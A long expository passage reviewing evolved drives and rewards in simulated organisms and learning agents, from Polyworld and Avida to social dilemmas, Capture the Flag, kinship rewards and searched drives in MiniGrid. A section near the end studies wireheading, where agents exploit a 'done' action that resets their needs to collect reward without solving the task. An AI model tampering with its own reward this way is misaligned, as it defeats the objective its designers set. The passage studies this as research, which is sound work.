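Everything an organism does uses energy, including running its brain, and it replaces that energy by eating. It has two stores of energy. Activity drains both and food refills both, but an attack drains only the store that Yaeger calls health-energy. When health-energy reaches zero, the organism dies and turns into food containing whatever energy remains in the other store. An attacker can therefore kill an organism that still has plenty of energy left to eat.

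The simulator draws the world from each organism's position and feeds one row of pixels into the organism's neural network as vision. The network also receives the organism's health-energy level and a random number. Seven output neurons control eating, mating, fighting, moving, turning, the width of the field of view and the brightness of a patch on the front of the body. An organism eats if it is on top of food and its eating neuron is active enough. Two organisms can mate only if they overlap and their mating neurons are both active. Yaeger programmed these acts but gave the organisms no rules for when they should perform them.

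Genes set an organism's size, strength and top speed. They also set the layout of its network, such as how many groups of neurons it has, how densely the groups connect and how fast the connections change. They don't set the strength of each connection. The strengths start at random and change throughout life by Hebbian learning, a rule that goes back to the psychologist Donald Hebb, in which a connection grows stronger when the neurons at both ends are active together. Yaeger's version is

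$$s_{ij} \leftarrow s_{ij} + \eta\,(a_i - 0.5)(a_j - 0.5)$$

Here $s_{ij}$ is the strength of the connection from neuron $j$ to neuron $i$, $a_j$ is the activity of neuron $j$ at one step, $a_i$ is the activity of neuron $i$ at the next step, and $\eta$ is an inherited learning rate. Activity runs from 0 to 1. If $\eta$ is 0.1 and both activities are 0.9, the connection gains 0.1 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.016. If one activity is 0.9 and the other is 0.1, the connection loses 0.016.

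This learning rule has no term for whether the organism has just eaten or lost a fight. Eating affects learning only by changing the activity of some neurons, for example through the health-energy input. Polyworld's organisms therefore learn without a reward, whereas Ackley and Littman's agents get one from their inherited evaluation networks.

### Getting a population started

Organisms with random genes often fail to keep their numbers up, so Yaeger wrote a fitness score for the early part of a run. An organism earned points for eating, mating, moving, living out its full lifespan and dying with energy in reserve. Whenever deaths took the population below a set minimum, the simulator added a random organism, the offspring of two high scorers or, occasionally, a copy of the best organism so far. Once the organisms' own births kept the population going, the simulator stopped adding newcomers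 and the score no longer affected which organisms reproduced.

Some populations sustained themselves from the start and never needed the score. Others never became self-sustaining, and Yaeger leaves these out of his account of what evolved. In populations that became self-sustaining later, the score may have favoured organisms that ate and mated readily before selection by birth and death took over. The score can't directly explain behaviour that earned no points, such as fleeing from an attacker.

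In later experiments, Williams (2019), in *Neural Correlates of Adaptive Behavior*, turned the score off completely. All the first organisms had the same genome instead of random genes. Its default settings made them always ready to mate, drew them towards green, the colour of food, and turned them away from red, the colour of a fighting organism. The populations still had to evolve or die out, but some of the experimenter's influence had moved from the score into the starting genome. If their descendants approached food, selection had kept or improved a tendency that a person had first written.

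Williams's world also had a safety mechanism that reduced organisms' energy use when the population fell below 180 and increased it when the population rose above that number. This made it easier for a poorly adapted population to survive long enough to improve, without rewarding any particular behaviour.

### What evolved in Polyworld

Yaeger named four types of organism that appeared in more than one run.

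| Type | World | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Frenetic joggers | Edges wrap around, food easy to find | Run straight ahead at full speed, always ready to eat and mate |
| Indolent cannibals | Mostly worlds where offspring cost their parents no energy | Stay close to relatives, mate with them, kill them and eat them |
| Edge runners | Edges act as walls | Circle the edge, meeting mates and the remains of other runners |
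| Dervishes | Falling off the edge is fatal | Turn rapidly, which keeps them away from the edge |

Polyworld's cannibals show how easily an observer can credit an organism with the wrong drive. They seemed to live by eating each other, but when Yaeger stopped dead organisms from turning into food, the same type still evolved. Its main advantage was that mates were always nearby.

None of these four ways of life required eyesight. In other populations, organisms sped up when they saw something, ran from attackers or fought back, and a few slowed down at patches of food. The most recent run Yaeger describes produced organisms that sought out food and circled it while they ate. Some also followed other organisms, occasionally in small swarms. This foraging and following never appeared in earlier versions of Polyworld, where every neuron was connected to every other.

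Later work examined how selection had changed the neural networks. Williams describes ten pairs of runs. In each pair, one population evolved naturally. In the other, births and deaths happened at the same times as in the first, but the parents and the agents that died were chosen at random. Both populations could change through mutation and chance, but only the first could adapt. The researchers compared the "complexity" of the two populations' neural activity, a measure that is high when the neurons in a network influence one another without all doing the same thing.

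Complexity rose faster under selection than under random drift for about the first 4,000 steps, while the organisms were becoming able to support themselves. It then levelled off under selection, and by about step 7,000 the drifting populations were more complex. They remained so until the runs ended at step 30,000, but never evolved to forage or look for mates. Organisms selected for complexity alone spent much of their time turning in tight circles and seemed to ignore both food and mates.

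Selection seems to have favoured more complex networks only until the organisms could cope with their world. In Williams's own experiments, harder worlds led to larger changes in several properties of the networks, which fits this explanation. A complicated brain is weak evidence that an organism has evolved drives, since random drift produced even more complicated brains.

### Avida's payments

The organisms in Avida are short computer programs that copy themselves. In *The evolutionary origin of complex features*, Lenski, Ofria and colleagues (2003) filled each world with 3,600 copies of a 50-instruction program that could reproduce but do nothing else useful. Copying sometimes introduced errors. Each new program replaced its parent or a neighbour, so programs that copied themselves quickly tended to spread.

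A program got extra running time if it computed any of nine logic functions that the researchers had chosen. The easiest two each doubled its speed, and the hardest, EQU (for "equals"), made it 32 times faster. EQU compares two strings of binary digits and gives a 1 wherever they match and a 0 wherever they differ, so 1100 and 1010 give 1001. The real strings had 32 digits, and a program got no speedup if even one digit was wrong. It could get the speedup for each function only once in its life.

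The researchers also tried worlds that paid for fewer functions.

| Functions that earned running time | Populations | Populations that evolved EQU |
|---|---|---|
| All nine | 50 | 23 |
| EQU and all but one or two of the others | 360 | 124 |
| EQU only | 50 | 0 |

The populations rewarded only for EQU had more chances to find it, since they tried about 21.5 million different genomes on average, compared with 12.2 million where all nine functions were rewarded. But they got no reward for simpler functions, so selection did not favor keeping the code for them. In one lineage that Lenski and colleagues traced, the first program to compute EQU needed 35 of its instructions to do so, and 22 of these also served simpler functions. No single simpler function was essential, because for each one, at least one population evolved EQU without it.

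In the same lineage, the mutation just before the one that produced EQU had cut the program's fitness by more than half. When the researchers reversed the harmful mutation in the first EQU program, it could no longer compute EQU.

*Evolution of genetic organization in digital organisms* describes Avida as combining an intrinsic selection criterion, self-reproduction, with an external one that the researcher provides. Programs must copy themselves to leave descendants, and no one ranks them, but the experimenter decides which computations speed up copying.

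Lenski and colleagues call these increases in speed "rewards", but the programs don't learn from them. A program that computes EQU runs faster afterwards, but its instructions stay the same and it has no greater tendency to compute EQU again. The population changes because the faster program leaves more copies of itself.

Avida runs programs faster if they perform simple functions, which lets them make more copies of themselves. Such programs become common, although no individual program learns to perform the functions. Speeding up these programs helped their lineages evolve a hard function, much as a shaping reward helps a learner reach its goal. However, the extra speed is part of fitness, and the programs have no reward function.

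### Programs that learn from their mistakes

Some Avida programs do evolve to learn during their lives, though still not from the experimenter's bonuses. In *The Evolutionary Origin of Associative Learning*, Pontes, Mobley and colleagues (2020) placed each program at the start of a winding trail of nutrients. The program could sense a number at its location, turn by 45 degrees and step forwards or back. The number was always 0 where the trail went straight and −1 off the trail. Two other numbers marked left and right turns, and these were different in every life, so no program could inherit knowledge of which was which.

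A program's score rose with each new piece of the trail it visited and fell with each step off the trail. The program couldn't sense this score, which affected only how fast its offspring would run, so it could not have learned from the score.

Many of the successful programs never learned. They always turned the same way at a bend and, if that took them off the trail, stepped back and turned the other way. This strategy, which Pontes and colleagues call error recovery, earned about 80% of the maximum score. Other programs made such a mistake once, stored the number that had led to it and turned correctly from then on, which earned up to 99%. In the first experiment, learning evolved in about 7% of populations where the trail began predictably and in none of 50 where it didn't. Without a predictable start, the programs never evolved the basic trail-following skills that learning could build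 on.

Learning could appear suddenly. In one lineage, a single mutation made a program store the current number in memory after it recovered from an error, and its descendants' performance jumped from 81% to 98%. The code for storing numbers had been there for many generations without doing anything useful.

Ferguson and Ofria (2023), in *Potentiating Mutations Facilitate the Evolution of Associative Learning in Digital Organisms*, examined how much such histories matter. They ran 200 populations on a simpler version of the task; 16 evolved learning and 140 relied on error correction. They then restarted evolution about 50 times from each of many points along four lineages that had evolved learning. In one lineage, learning evolved in 20% of the restarts from the 400th genetic change and 84% of those from the 500th. Single mutations could sharply raise the odds of evolving learning, even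 when they had seemed unimportant when they arose.

Pontes and colleagues think that a system of values evolved along with the programs' behaviour. A program that backs away from an empty location in effect gives it a negative value, and learning extends this response to the number that led there. In psychologists' terms, the empty location acts like a primary punishment and the number like a secondary one. But no separate part of the program produces a rating, so the "value" is just our description of how its instructions respond.

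### Larger worlds without rewards

Faster hardware has made much larger populations possible. *Eco-evolutionary dynamics of non-episodic neuroevolution in large multi-agent environments* (Hamon, Nisioti and Moulin-Frier, 2023) simulated thousands of agents in a grid of about 100,000 cells without resetting it. An agent's energy falls steadily and rises when it eats. If its energy stays above a threshold for long enough, it has a child, which inherits a slightly altered copy of its neural network. If its energy stays below the threshold for too long, it dies. Food grows back faster near other food, so a population that eats too much can use up its food supply, and three of the five runs collapsed.

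In one of the surviving runs, some agents travelled in straight lines and ate whatever they came across, while others stayed beside a patch of food and ate sparingly. Hamon and colleagues then tested 50 agents, each alone in a small world with 10, 20 or 60 pieces of food that didn't grow back. They measured greed by dividing the time into short periods and counting how often an agent that could see food ate some. Nine of the 50 were greedier when food was scarce than when it was plentiful.

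These nine didn't learn this in the lab, since an agent's network weights stay fixed for life, although the network has a memory. They weren't responding to their own energy levels either, because agents can see food, walls and each other but have no sensor for energy.

Bejjani, Van Amburg and colleagues (2025), in *The Emergence of Complex Behavior in Large-Scale Ecological Environments*, built worlds with over a million cells and more than 60,000 agents. Their agents need water, energy and "biomass", the material for making offspring, and can sense how much of each they carry. They can't learn during their lives and have no memory. When they die, their biomass stays in place.

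In one world with a beach, agents without a compass wandered inland, couldn't find their way back to the water and died. They moved nearly all the biomass onto dry land, and the population died out after about 185,000 steps. In a matching run, agents with a compass began to travel inland, collect the biomass and return to the sea. They had cleared the beach by step 200,000, and their population lasted the full two million steps. Agents with a compass evolved these trips in every run on grids of 256 by 256 cells or larger, but less reliably on smaller grids.

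In other experiments, agents with eyesight moved less and ate more than blind ones. They attacked less often but made about three kills for every four attacks. Bejjani and colleagues take this as a sign of specialised predation, though they warn that blind agents sometimes killed at a high rate too, apparently because those agents had gathered in dense clusters.

### When does such an organism have a drive?

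An organism can get what it needs without having a drive to get it. Frenetic joggers need food and find plenty, but only because they run into it. They have at most a drive to run, and would probably run straight past the food if someone put it all in one corner.

We could instead look for behaviour that keeps leading to the same outcome when conditions change. A robot vacuum cleaner passes this persistence test if it still reaches its charger after someone moves it. The test is too easy on its own, since a marble in a bowl also reaches the bottom from any starting point. Passing is some evidence of a drive only if the organism reaches the outcome by sensing where it is or what has gone wrong, and responding to that.

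Another test is whether an internal state changes what the organism does in the same surroundings, as hunger does in a rat. This is closer to Hull's idea of a drive. An organism might pass this test without persisting, for example if low energy only made it thrash about.

Polyworld's foragers do well on the persistence test. Food grows in unpredictable places, and they turn towards it and stay with it. It is less clear whether they are pursuing food or just the colour green. Yaeger suggests that an attraction to anything bright or moving would be enough to explain why organisms follow each other, and a similar attraction to green could explain the foraging. An experimenter could settle this by adding green objects that can't be eaten, or by changing the colour of the food, and watching what the foragers and their descendants did.

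It is unknown whether the foragers pass the internal-state test. Their networks receive their health-energy level as an input, but that input may not affect their behaviour. Yaeger describes the organisms that slow down on food as noticing that their energy is rising and stopping until it no longer does. If he is right, they clearly pass, but he had watched their behaviour without analysing their networks, and the sight of food alone might slow them down. Holding the energy input constant while an organism ate would show which explanation was right.

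In Avida, the best candidates are the programs that Pontes and colleagues evolved to relearn. The researchers swapped the numbers for left and right near the end of each trail. In 10 of 900 populations, programs evolved that could cope with any number of swaps, although their ancestors had experienced only one per life. These programs stayed on course even with numbers they had never met. They persist strongly in following the trail, and because they respond to the trail itself, they would follow it just as well if doing so no longer gave their offspring any running time.

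These programs also have an internal state that affects their behaviour. The same number can make a program turn left or right, depending on what it has stored in memory. But this state only affects how the program stays on the trail, not how strongly it is inclined to stay there, whereas hunger makes a rat more inclined to eat. The relearning programs have a drive if a steady push is enough, but not if a drive must vary with the organism's condition. By the first standard, programs that recover from every error without learning also have one. Programs that compute EQU don't have a drive by either standard, because nothing in them responds when the computation goes wrong.

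Under the earlier definition, a drive needs only a steady push, so the internal-state test identifies a narrower group, the drives that work like hunger. Some philosophers would also consider how selection produced the organism, but both tests apply to the organism as it is now.

Bejjani and colleagues' agents would be ideal for the internal-state test. An agent that collects biomass inland eventually has to turn back. It might do so because it senses that its water is low, or it might turn at random and then keep to whatever heading brings it to the sea. Because the agents have no memory, an experimenter could give one the same surroundings and compass heading twice, first with a full water store and then with a nearly empty one, and compare the probabilities that its network assigned to each action. A shift towards turning back would be good evidence of something like thirst. The persistence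 test might go less well, because these agents can detect water only in their own cell. If the sea moved to the other side of the beach, thirst would probably send them the wrong way.

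## Evolved rewards for cooperation and competition

When agents depend on one another, a good reward must suit the other agents' rewards as well as the agent's own abilities and surroundings. For example, agents that all enjoy hard work can produce enough food for the whole group, but one such agent among idlers may go hungry.

### Dilemmas over apples

*Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior* (Wang, Hughes and colleagues, 2019) studies two games in which private gain harms the group. Five agents play for 1,000 steps, and an agent receives a reward of 1 for each apple it collects. In Cleanup, apples grow only if an agent leaves the field to clear waste from a distant water supply, and clearing waste earns no reward. In Harvest, apples grow back faster near other apples, and a patch picked bare doesn't recover. In both games, an agent can also give up 1 unit of reward to reduce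 another agent's reward by 50.

The agents learned from these gains and losses plus an internal reward. A small neural network computed the internal reward from how well each of the five players had recently done, which the researchers measured as

$$e_j^t = 0.975\,e_j^{t-1} + r_j^t$$

Here $r_j^t$ is what player $j$ gained or lost at step $t$, and an apple collected 27 steps ago counts about half as much as one collected now. Selection, rather than learning, changed the network's weights, so an agent could inherit something like pleasure in others' success, or envy of it.

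Selection usually works against a reward that makes agents clean. Suppose that one cleaner's work brings each of the five players, including the cleaner, 10 apples, but takes time in which the cleaner could have picked 15. The group gains 35 apples, but the cleaner ends up with 5 fewer than if it had kept picking. In randomly mixed groups, the reward will therefore die out, even though five cleaners playing together would each gain 35 apples.

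Wang and colleagues tried two ways around this. In the first, they ranked agents by how cooperative they had recently been and grouped those of similar rank. In Cleanup the ranking depended on time spent cleaning, and in Harvest on how far an agent's return had fallen below its group's average.

The other approach was to evolve the rewards separately from the policies. In each game, all five players had different policies but the same reward network. Selection favoured policies that earned the most for their own player, and reward networks whose groups earned the most in total.

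| Internal reward | Grouping | Group return in Cleanup | Group return in Harvest |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Random | About 0 | About 400 |
| None | Similar agents | About 0 | About 400 |
| One per agent | Random | No better | Moderately better |
| One per agent | Similar agents | Very high | Very high |
| Shared by the group | Random | As high as with matching | As high as with matching |

A group in Harvest gets a return of 400 when everyone picks apples as fast as possible. Groups with a shared reward also did as well as agents from earlier work that had a hand-written aversion to inequality.

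Matching similar agents achieved nothing without an internal reward, presumably because an agent that is rewarded only for its own apples has no reason to start cleaning, whoever its partners are. Sharing a reward network works because no player can exploit another with a different network, so the network's success is the same as the group's.

However, the researchers designed both solutions themselves, by writing a measure of cooperativeness that no agent could fake and by having groups share a reward. The experiment is good evidence that selection can find an altruistic reward once something protects altruists from exploitation, but it doesn't show how that protection would arise.

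The two games also favoured different rewards. In Cleanup, it seems to have been enough for agents to find each other's success rewarding. The network for Harvest had two strong parts that worked against each other. Wang and colleagues think this may have kept agents from tolerating greedy neighbours. An internal reward based on the apples agents expected to collect, rather than those they had collected, was less reliable, probably because it was of little use until the agents had learned to predict well.

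Group return can be high even when it is shared very unequally. Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026), in *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, tested hand-written social rewards in versions of the same games and found that the most productive settings often left one agent with almost nothing. They also dropped Wang and colleagues' unrealistic assumption that agents have direct access to everyone else's rewards. Instead, each agent learned to predict its own reward and used these predictions to judge how well the others were doing. The agents still learned to cooperate, so evolved social rewards may not need direct access either.

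### Capture the Flag

Winning is the obvious reward in competitive games, but it comes too rarely to learn from. In *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018) trained agents to play Capture the Flag in a version of the video game Quake III Arena. Two teams of two tried to carry off each other's flags on randomly generated maps. Each agent chose 4,500 actions in a five-minute game, and agents rewarded only for the final result learned nothing.

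The researchers therefore gave each of 30 agents its own weights on thirteen game events, such as picking up a flag or seeing a teammate capture one. The agents learned from these weighted events, but selection depended only on winning. The researchers used population-based training, comparing two agents by estimating the chance that a team of one would beat a team of the other. The weaker agent then copied the stronger one's event weights, policy and settings, and some of the copied numbers changed by 20% at random.

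Selection could determine only how rewarding or punishing each event was for an agent. The researchers had decided in advance which events were good and which were bad, and a change of 20% can't change a number's sign.

After about 450,000 games, the agents won more often than strong human players, the first learning agents to do so in this kind of game. In a tournament with 40 people, pairs of agents captured an average of 16 more flags per game than pairs of humans. Two professional game testers practised against the agents for twelve hours and won only 25% of games on new maps, although they could win consistently on a single map once they had studied the agents' routes. The agents had faster reactions and better aim than people, but they still outperformed them when the researchers reduced the agents' aim to a human level.

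Some of this success seems to be due to the evolved weights. Jaderberg and colleagues trained a similar population with the standard Quake points as its reward. In a test without opponents, pairs of these agents fetched 14 flags per match, while pairs with evolved weights and the same type of neural network fetched 23. But part of the difference may come from the researchers' choice to count all thirteen events. The Quake points left out seven of them, including everything the opponents did with a flag, and included no penalties.

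Early in training, agents had a large reward for picking up the opponents' flag. Later this reward shrank, while the reward for tagging opponents and the penalty for their captures roughly doubled, and agents spent more time defending their base. Better opponents may have made defence more valuable, or the agents may have mastered picking up flags. The experiment can't separate these explanations because all 30 agents improved together. Training beginners against the final population would help by showing whether the early reward weights still suit beginners when the opponents are strong.

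Language models can also write rewards for teams. In *LERO* (2025), a model started with a simple measure of distance and repeatedly rewrote it into rewards for particular kinds of teamwork.

Even with a single opponent, several reward functions can serve the same goal. In *Learning to Win, Lose and Cooperate through Reward Signal Evolution*, Muszyński, Hofmann and Wang (2021) trained an agent to control one paddle in Pong. Its reward was 0 or 1 depending on whether the ball was behind the opponent, between the paddles or behind the agent, which allows eight reward functions. For winning, the search settled on rewarding the agent only when the ball was behind the opponent. For keeping rallies long, it settled on rewarding the agent when the ball was either behind the opponent or between the paddles, but rewarding it only when the ball was between the paddles worked equally well on average.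 For losing, the search settled on a reward of zero everywhere, though the agent lost just as reliably with several other reward functions.

### Writing gene survival into the reward

In *Mimicking Evolution with Reinforcement Learning*, Abrantes, Abrantes and Oliehoek (2020) wrote a reward into the agents instead of evolving one. They derived it from what selection favours, the survival of genes. They argue that when agents evolve together, each agent's changes alter what is good for the others, so their rewards keep evolving with "no clear fixed point". Evolving rewards is also slow.

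If agents A and B have four genes each and three of them match, their kinship is 3/4. At every step of its life, A's reward is the sum of its kinship with all living agents, including itself.

- While only A and B are alive, A gets 1 + 0.75 = 1.75 per step.
- If B has a child identical to itself, A gets 1 + 0.75 + 0.75 = 2.5 per step.
- When A dies, it gets a final reward equal to the discounted sum of its kinship with the agents alive at each later step.

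With the final reward, an agent can get more reward by dying to save a relative than by surviving. Suppose that A is old and has only enough food to keep either itself or its relative B alive, and that the discount factor is 0.9. If A eats the food, it lives for two more steps while B starves, and A gets 1 + 0.9 = 1.9. If A dies now and B lives for another ten steps, A's final reward is 0.75 × (1 + 0.9 + … + 0.9⁹), or about 4.9.

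Something similar happened in Abrantes and colleagues' first simulated world, where five families gathered food, attacked each other and reproduced by copying themselves. The agents first learned to survive and to attack everyone they met. As they began to reproduce, they met relatives more often, and violence within families peaked. They then learned to spare their relatives. Finally, old agents that could no longer reproduce began to let younger relatives kill them and take their food. The agents didn't have to learn to recognise kin, because kinship was one of their inputs.

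Families trained with this reward drove families produced by a standard evolutionary algorithm to extinction. But that algorithm evolved policies directly and wasn't designed for worlds where opponents also change. Abrantes and colleagues didn't compare their reward with an evolved one, so we don't know whether building in a reward produces fitter agents than letting one evolve.

A reward for gene survival may not be the best one for a given learner, because it is based on fitness, and learners with limited abilities often do better with something else. Abrantes and colleagues say only that their reward is always aligned with fitness, not that it is the best. In several experiments, they used a version that gave more frequent feedback to speed up training. Calculating the reward also requires knowing how many of the agent's relatives are alive everywhere, even after the agent dies, which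 is possible only in a simulation.

*Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors* (Rosseau, Avalos and Nowé, 2025) applies the same measure of kinship to any game with payoffs. In biology, "inclusive fitness" means success that includes an organism's effect on its relatives. An agent's inclusive reward is its own payoff plus the payoff of every other agent multiplied by the kinship $h$ between the two.

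Take the prisoner's dilemma, in which cooperating costs an agent $c = 1$ and gives the other agent $b = 2$. Each agent does better by defecting, whatever the other does, yet both would gain if both cooperated. If A and B have a kinship of 3/4, A's inclusive rewards are:

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 1 + 0.75 × 1 = 1.75 | −1 + 0.75 × 2 = 0.5 |
| A defects | 2 + 0.75 × (−1) = 1.25 | 0 |

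In both columns, A now gets $hb - c = 0.5$ more by cooperating than by defecting. With a kinship of 1/4, the difference would be −0.5, and A would defect. The condition $hb > c$ has the same form as Hamilton's rule, which biologists use to predict when helping relatives can spread.

Rosseau and colleagues tested this reward on 64 agents with different combinations of six genes. The agents could tell their opponents apart but couldn't see their genes. They learned to cooperate with opponents related closely enough to satisfy the rule, while agents without the inclusive reward always defected. In a second experiment, agents couldn't tell opponents apart but mostly met others with the same genes. Cooperation became more common as contact with outsiders fell and as the benefit of cooperating rose.

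The match with Hamilton's rule is unsurprising, because the agents were trained to maximize only their immediate reward and the arithmetic in the table already determines what a competent learner will do. The experiment shows that the agents could learn this behavior, but not that selection would produce such a reward.

Selection might well produce a less generous one. Two agents drawn at random from those 64 share half their genes on average, so each would help a typical stranger whenever the benefit was more than twice the cost. But a gene doesn't become more common relative to its alternatives when its carriers help everybody equally. For this reason, biologists usually measure relatedness against the population average, which gives a typical stranger a relatedness of zero.

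Rosseau and colleagues have only proposed the rest of their programme, which would compare three rewards in Neural MMO, a simulated world where agents forage and fight. If agents A and B are alive and B has an identical child, a "longevity" reward would count each distinct genotype once and give A 1.75 per step. A "combined" reward, the same as Abrantes and colleagues', would give 2.5. A "replication" reward would give 0.75 once, for the birth.

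Rosseau and colleagues hope for relationships that don't reduce to teams. If A shares 60% of its genes with both B and C, but B and C share only 20% with each other, A might learn to mediate between two enemies. Abrantes and colleagues had already trained agents with 33 possible degrees of kinship, and these agents became better at keeping their genes alive. Rosseau and colleagues aren't convinced that this produced anything beyond team behaviour, and they haven't yet tested for such relationships in their own experiments.

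### When the best reward depends on other agents' rewards

The optimal reward problem takes the range of environments as given. If other agents are also learning, their behaviour is part of the environment and depends on their rewards.

Alger (2023), in *Evolutionarily stable preferences*, gives an example with two people fishing in the same lake. If one puts in effort $x$ and the other puts in $y$, the first person's fitness is

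$$w(x,y) = \left(10 - \tfrac{y}{2}\right)x - x^2$$

Each knows what the other wants. Some people want only their own fitness, while spiteful people want their own fitness minus half of the other person's. Solving for the effort that each will choose gives these fitnesses:

| | Partner wants own fitness | Partner is spiteful |
|---|---|---|
| Wants own fitness | 16 | 14.98 |
| Spiteful | 16.02 | 14.81 |

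A spiteful person fishes harder, which leaves fewer fish for the other person, who responds by fishing less. Spite can therefore invade a population of people who want only fitness. But in a population of spiteful people, a newcomer who wants only fitness does better than the residents, so neither preference is best in every population.

A stable preference can still exist if the weight on the other person's fitness can take any value. By the same equations, no rare mutant can then do better than residents with a weight of −0.2. But everybody in that population has a fitness of about 15.6. They would have 16 if they all wanted only their own fitness, and 16.7 if they all valued the other person's fitness as much as their own, though mutants can invade both of those populations.

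This result depends on people knowing each other's preferences. *Preference Evolution under Partner Choice* (Wang and Wu, 2023) discusses earlier work which found that self-interested behaviour becomes stable if preferences are completely hidden. Learning agents may fall between these two cases, since an agent that meets the same partner repeatedly can adapt to the partner's behaviour without knowing its reward.

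Wang and Wu prove that when people can freely leave one partner for another, one kind of preference does at least as well as any rival, however common either is. People with this preference care only about interactions with others who share it, and in those they want the highest joint payoff. This protects them from exploitation, much as matching protected Wang and colleagues' cleaners. The result suggests that a single best reward may exist in some social environments.

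Experiments provide less direct evidence that the best reward depends on other agents' rewards. The mix of sociable and fearful prey in Kanagawa and Doya's populations might mean that each reward does better when it is rare. Wang and colleagues' results are also consistent with this dependence, since rewards that made agents cooperate succeeded only among agents with similar rewards. Moving an evolved reward from one group to another would be a clearer test. An agent with the shared reward from Cleanup, placed among four agents rewarded only for their own apples, would probably spend the game cleaning while the others ate.

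## Evolved rewards tested against hand-written ones

Rewards found by search have often been tested against weak baselines. Singh and colleagues, for example, compared their best rewards with the fitness-based reward, which gave their agents little guidance. An evolved reward is useful in practice only if it performs about as well as a reward that an engineer writes by hand using knowledge of the task, or if it saves the engineer work. Wang and colleagues' evolved social rewards matched a hand-written aversion to inequality, and Jaderberg and colleagues' evolved event weights beat the standard Quake points. But neither experiment tested what happens when agents meet a loophole that was absent during evolution.

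### A hand-written drive with a reset button

In *Satisfied, Not Solving*, Metoyer (2026) tested a hand-written version of Keramati and Gutkin's drive-reduction reward. The agents acted in MiniGrid, a collection of small grid worlds with rooms, keys and doors. One task, DoorKey, required an agent to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal within 640 steps. The agent earned up to 1 for succeeding, depending on its speed, and nothing for failing, so an untrained agent got very little feedback.

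To give agents more guidance, Metoyer added three "needs", for seeing new views, grasping objects and opening doors. They are needs only in name, because an agent that leaves them unmet comes to no harm. Each need $h$ is a number between 0 and 1 that starts every episode at 0.5, rises slowly and falls when the matching event happens. The reward is again the fall in the drive $D$, which is now the sum of the squared needs:

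$$D = h_{\text{explore}}^2 + h_{\text{grasp}}^2 + h_{\text{open}}^2$$

At the start of an episode, the drive is 3 × 0.25 = 0.75. Grasping the key immediately would reduce the corresponding need to zero and earn a reward of 0.25.

MiniGrid also has an action called "done", which normally has no effect in this task. In some runs, Metoyer made it reset all three needs to zero. Taking this action at the start immediately earns 0.75, the most the agent could earn by exploring, grasping the key and opening the door. Researchers call this kind of tampering with one's own reward "wireheading".

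Without discounting, a drive-reduction reward can't total more than the starting drive, here 0.75, however often the agent presses the button. The agent still does best by pressing once or twice and then going to the goal. In each of 200 sampled layouts, Metoyer found a route of this kind worth at least 1.46, even with discounting.

The agents learned by proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard method that changes the policy in small steps. Without the reset, 71 of 80 agents learned to solve DoorKey. With it, only 2 of 80 did, and the policies in this group stayed close to random, earning about 0.7 per episode, less than half of what the best routes offered. In one setting, Metoyer also trained agents on the task reward alone. Of these, 11 of 20 solved the task, compared with 1 of 20 that had the needs and the reset, so a satisfaction signal that agents could top up themselves was worse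 than no signal.

Metoyer offers an untested explanation. An agent that acts at random presses the button on about one step in seven, which is enough to collect nearly all the reward available from the needs. These many small rewards may then obscure the rare reward for reaching the goal.

The formula suggests another reason. A reset sets the grasping need to zero, and the need then rises by 1/160 per step, reaching only 0.125 after 20 steps. Picking up the key at that point earns 0.016 instead of 0.25, so the reward barely guides the agent towards it.

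Penalizing each button press fixed the problem. With a penalty of 0.01 per press, 3 of 20 agents solved the task, and with a penalty of 0.1, all 20 did. However, this fix requires the designer to know about the button.

### A search over twelve numbers

Might a reward found by selection avoid this failure? The search over innate drives in *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut*, a follow-up from November 2026, put the question to the test. Its four needs are tied to seeing a new view, picking something up, dropping something, and opening or closing a door or box. These events are generic, so picking up the right key counts no more than picking up any other object. Each need now has a weight $w$ in the drive:

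$$V = \sum_k w_k h_k^2$$

The search could set each need's weight, relief (how far one event lowers the need) and refill rate. Weights could range from −1 to 1. An agent loses reward when it relieves a need with a negative weight, so the search could also have produced an aversion to dropping things.

Metoyer ran two searches over these twelve numbers. One used CMA-ES, an evolution strategy designed to optimise lists of numbers. It draws a generation of candidates from a bell-shaped distribution, tests them, and moves the centre of the distribution towards the best ones. It also stretches the distribution in directions that have worked well. The other search drew candidates at random, without using earlier results. Each search tried 120 candidates, and CMA-ES tested its candidates in 12 generations of 10.

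Metoyer trained six new agents with each candidate, three on DoorKey and three on UnlockPickup, another task with a key and a locked door. A candidate's score was its agents' success rate averaged over the whole of training, so it scored higher if they learned sooner. Metoyer then retested the best three candidates from each search with 20 new agents per candidate and entered the winner in a final comparison.

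Before the study began, Metoyer published the protocol and planned tests in a public repository. This practice, called preregistration, prevents researchers from making many comparisons and reporting only the ones that came out well. It also exposes wrong predictions, such as the 9 of 23 registered hypotheses that failed in the earlier study. One of these was that agents would keep pressing the reset button despite a penalty of 0.1.

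### Familiar and unfamiliar tasks

The final comparison used 20 new agents for each reward and task. The rewards included a bonus for unfamiliar views and the hand-written reward from the earlier study. Neither search had used the third task, KeyCorridor.

| Reward | DoorKey | UnlockPickup | KeyCorridor (unseen) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 0.286 | 0.003 | 0.004 |
| Task reward and novelty bonus | 0.603 | 0.006 | 0.064 |
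| Found by random search | 0.867 | 0.294 | 0.298 |
| Found by evolution strategy | 0.837 | 0.349 | 0.457 |
| Hand-written | 0.903 | 0.073 | 0.768 |

On KeyCorridor, the evolved reward clearly beat the task reward, the novelty bonus and the reward from random search, as Metoyer had predicted, but the hand-written reward did even better.

The hand-written reward had an advantage on this task because a person had limited it to the events that mattered, which were picking up the key and opening the door that started locked. On UnlockPickup, it counted any pickup and any door, and the evolved reward did much better. Metoyer had not preregistered a test comparing the two rewards, so these results are descriptive, but both gaps are large.

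KeyCorridor has several doors. The agent must open one to reach the side room that holds the key, then use the key to unlock another in front of the target. Opening the first door satisfies the evolved need to open things, and the need never refills. Metoyer suggests that it may be used up before the agent reaches the locked door, whereas the hand-written reward keeps drawing the agent towards that door. The two rewards differ both in which events count and in whether the need refills, so the experiment can't show which difference was decisive.

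The hand-written reward's poor result on UnlockPickup is also unexplained. The reward from random search did well despite slightly penalising dropping objects, so the evolved reward's bonus for dropping, which the hand-written reward lacks, probably doesn't explain the difference. In both searched rewards, the needs for picking up and opening never refill, so refilling may be why the hand-written reward did poorly. Switching off refilling in the hand-written reward would be an easy test.

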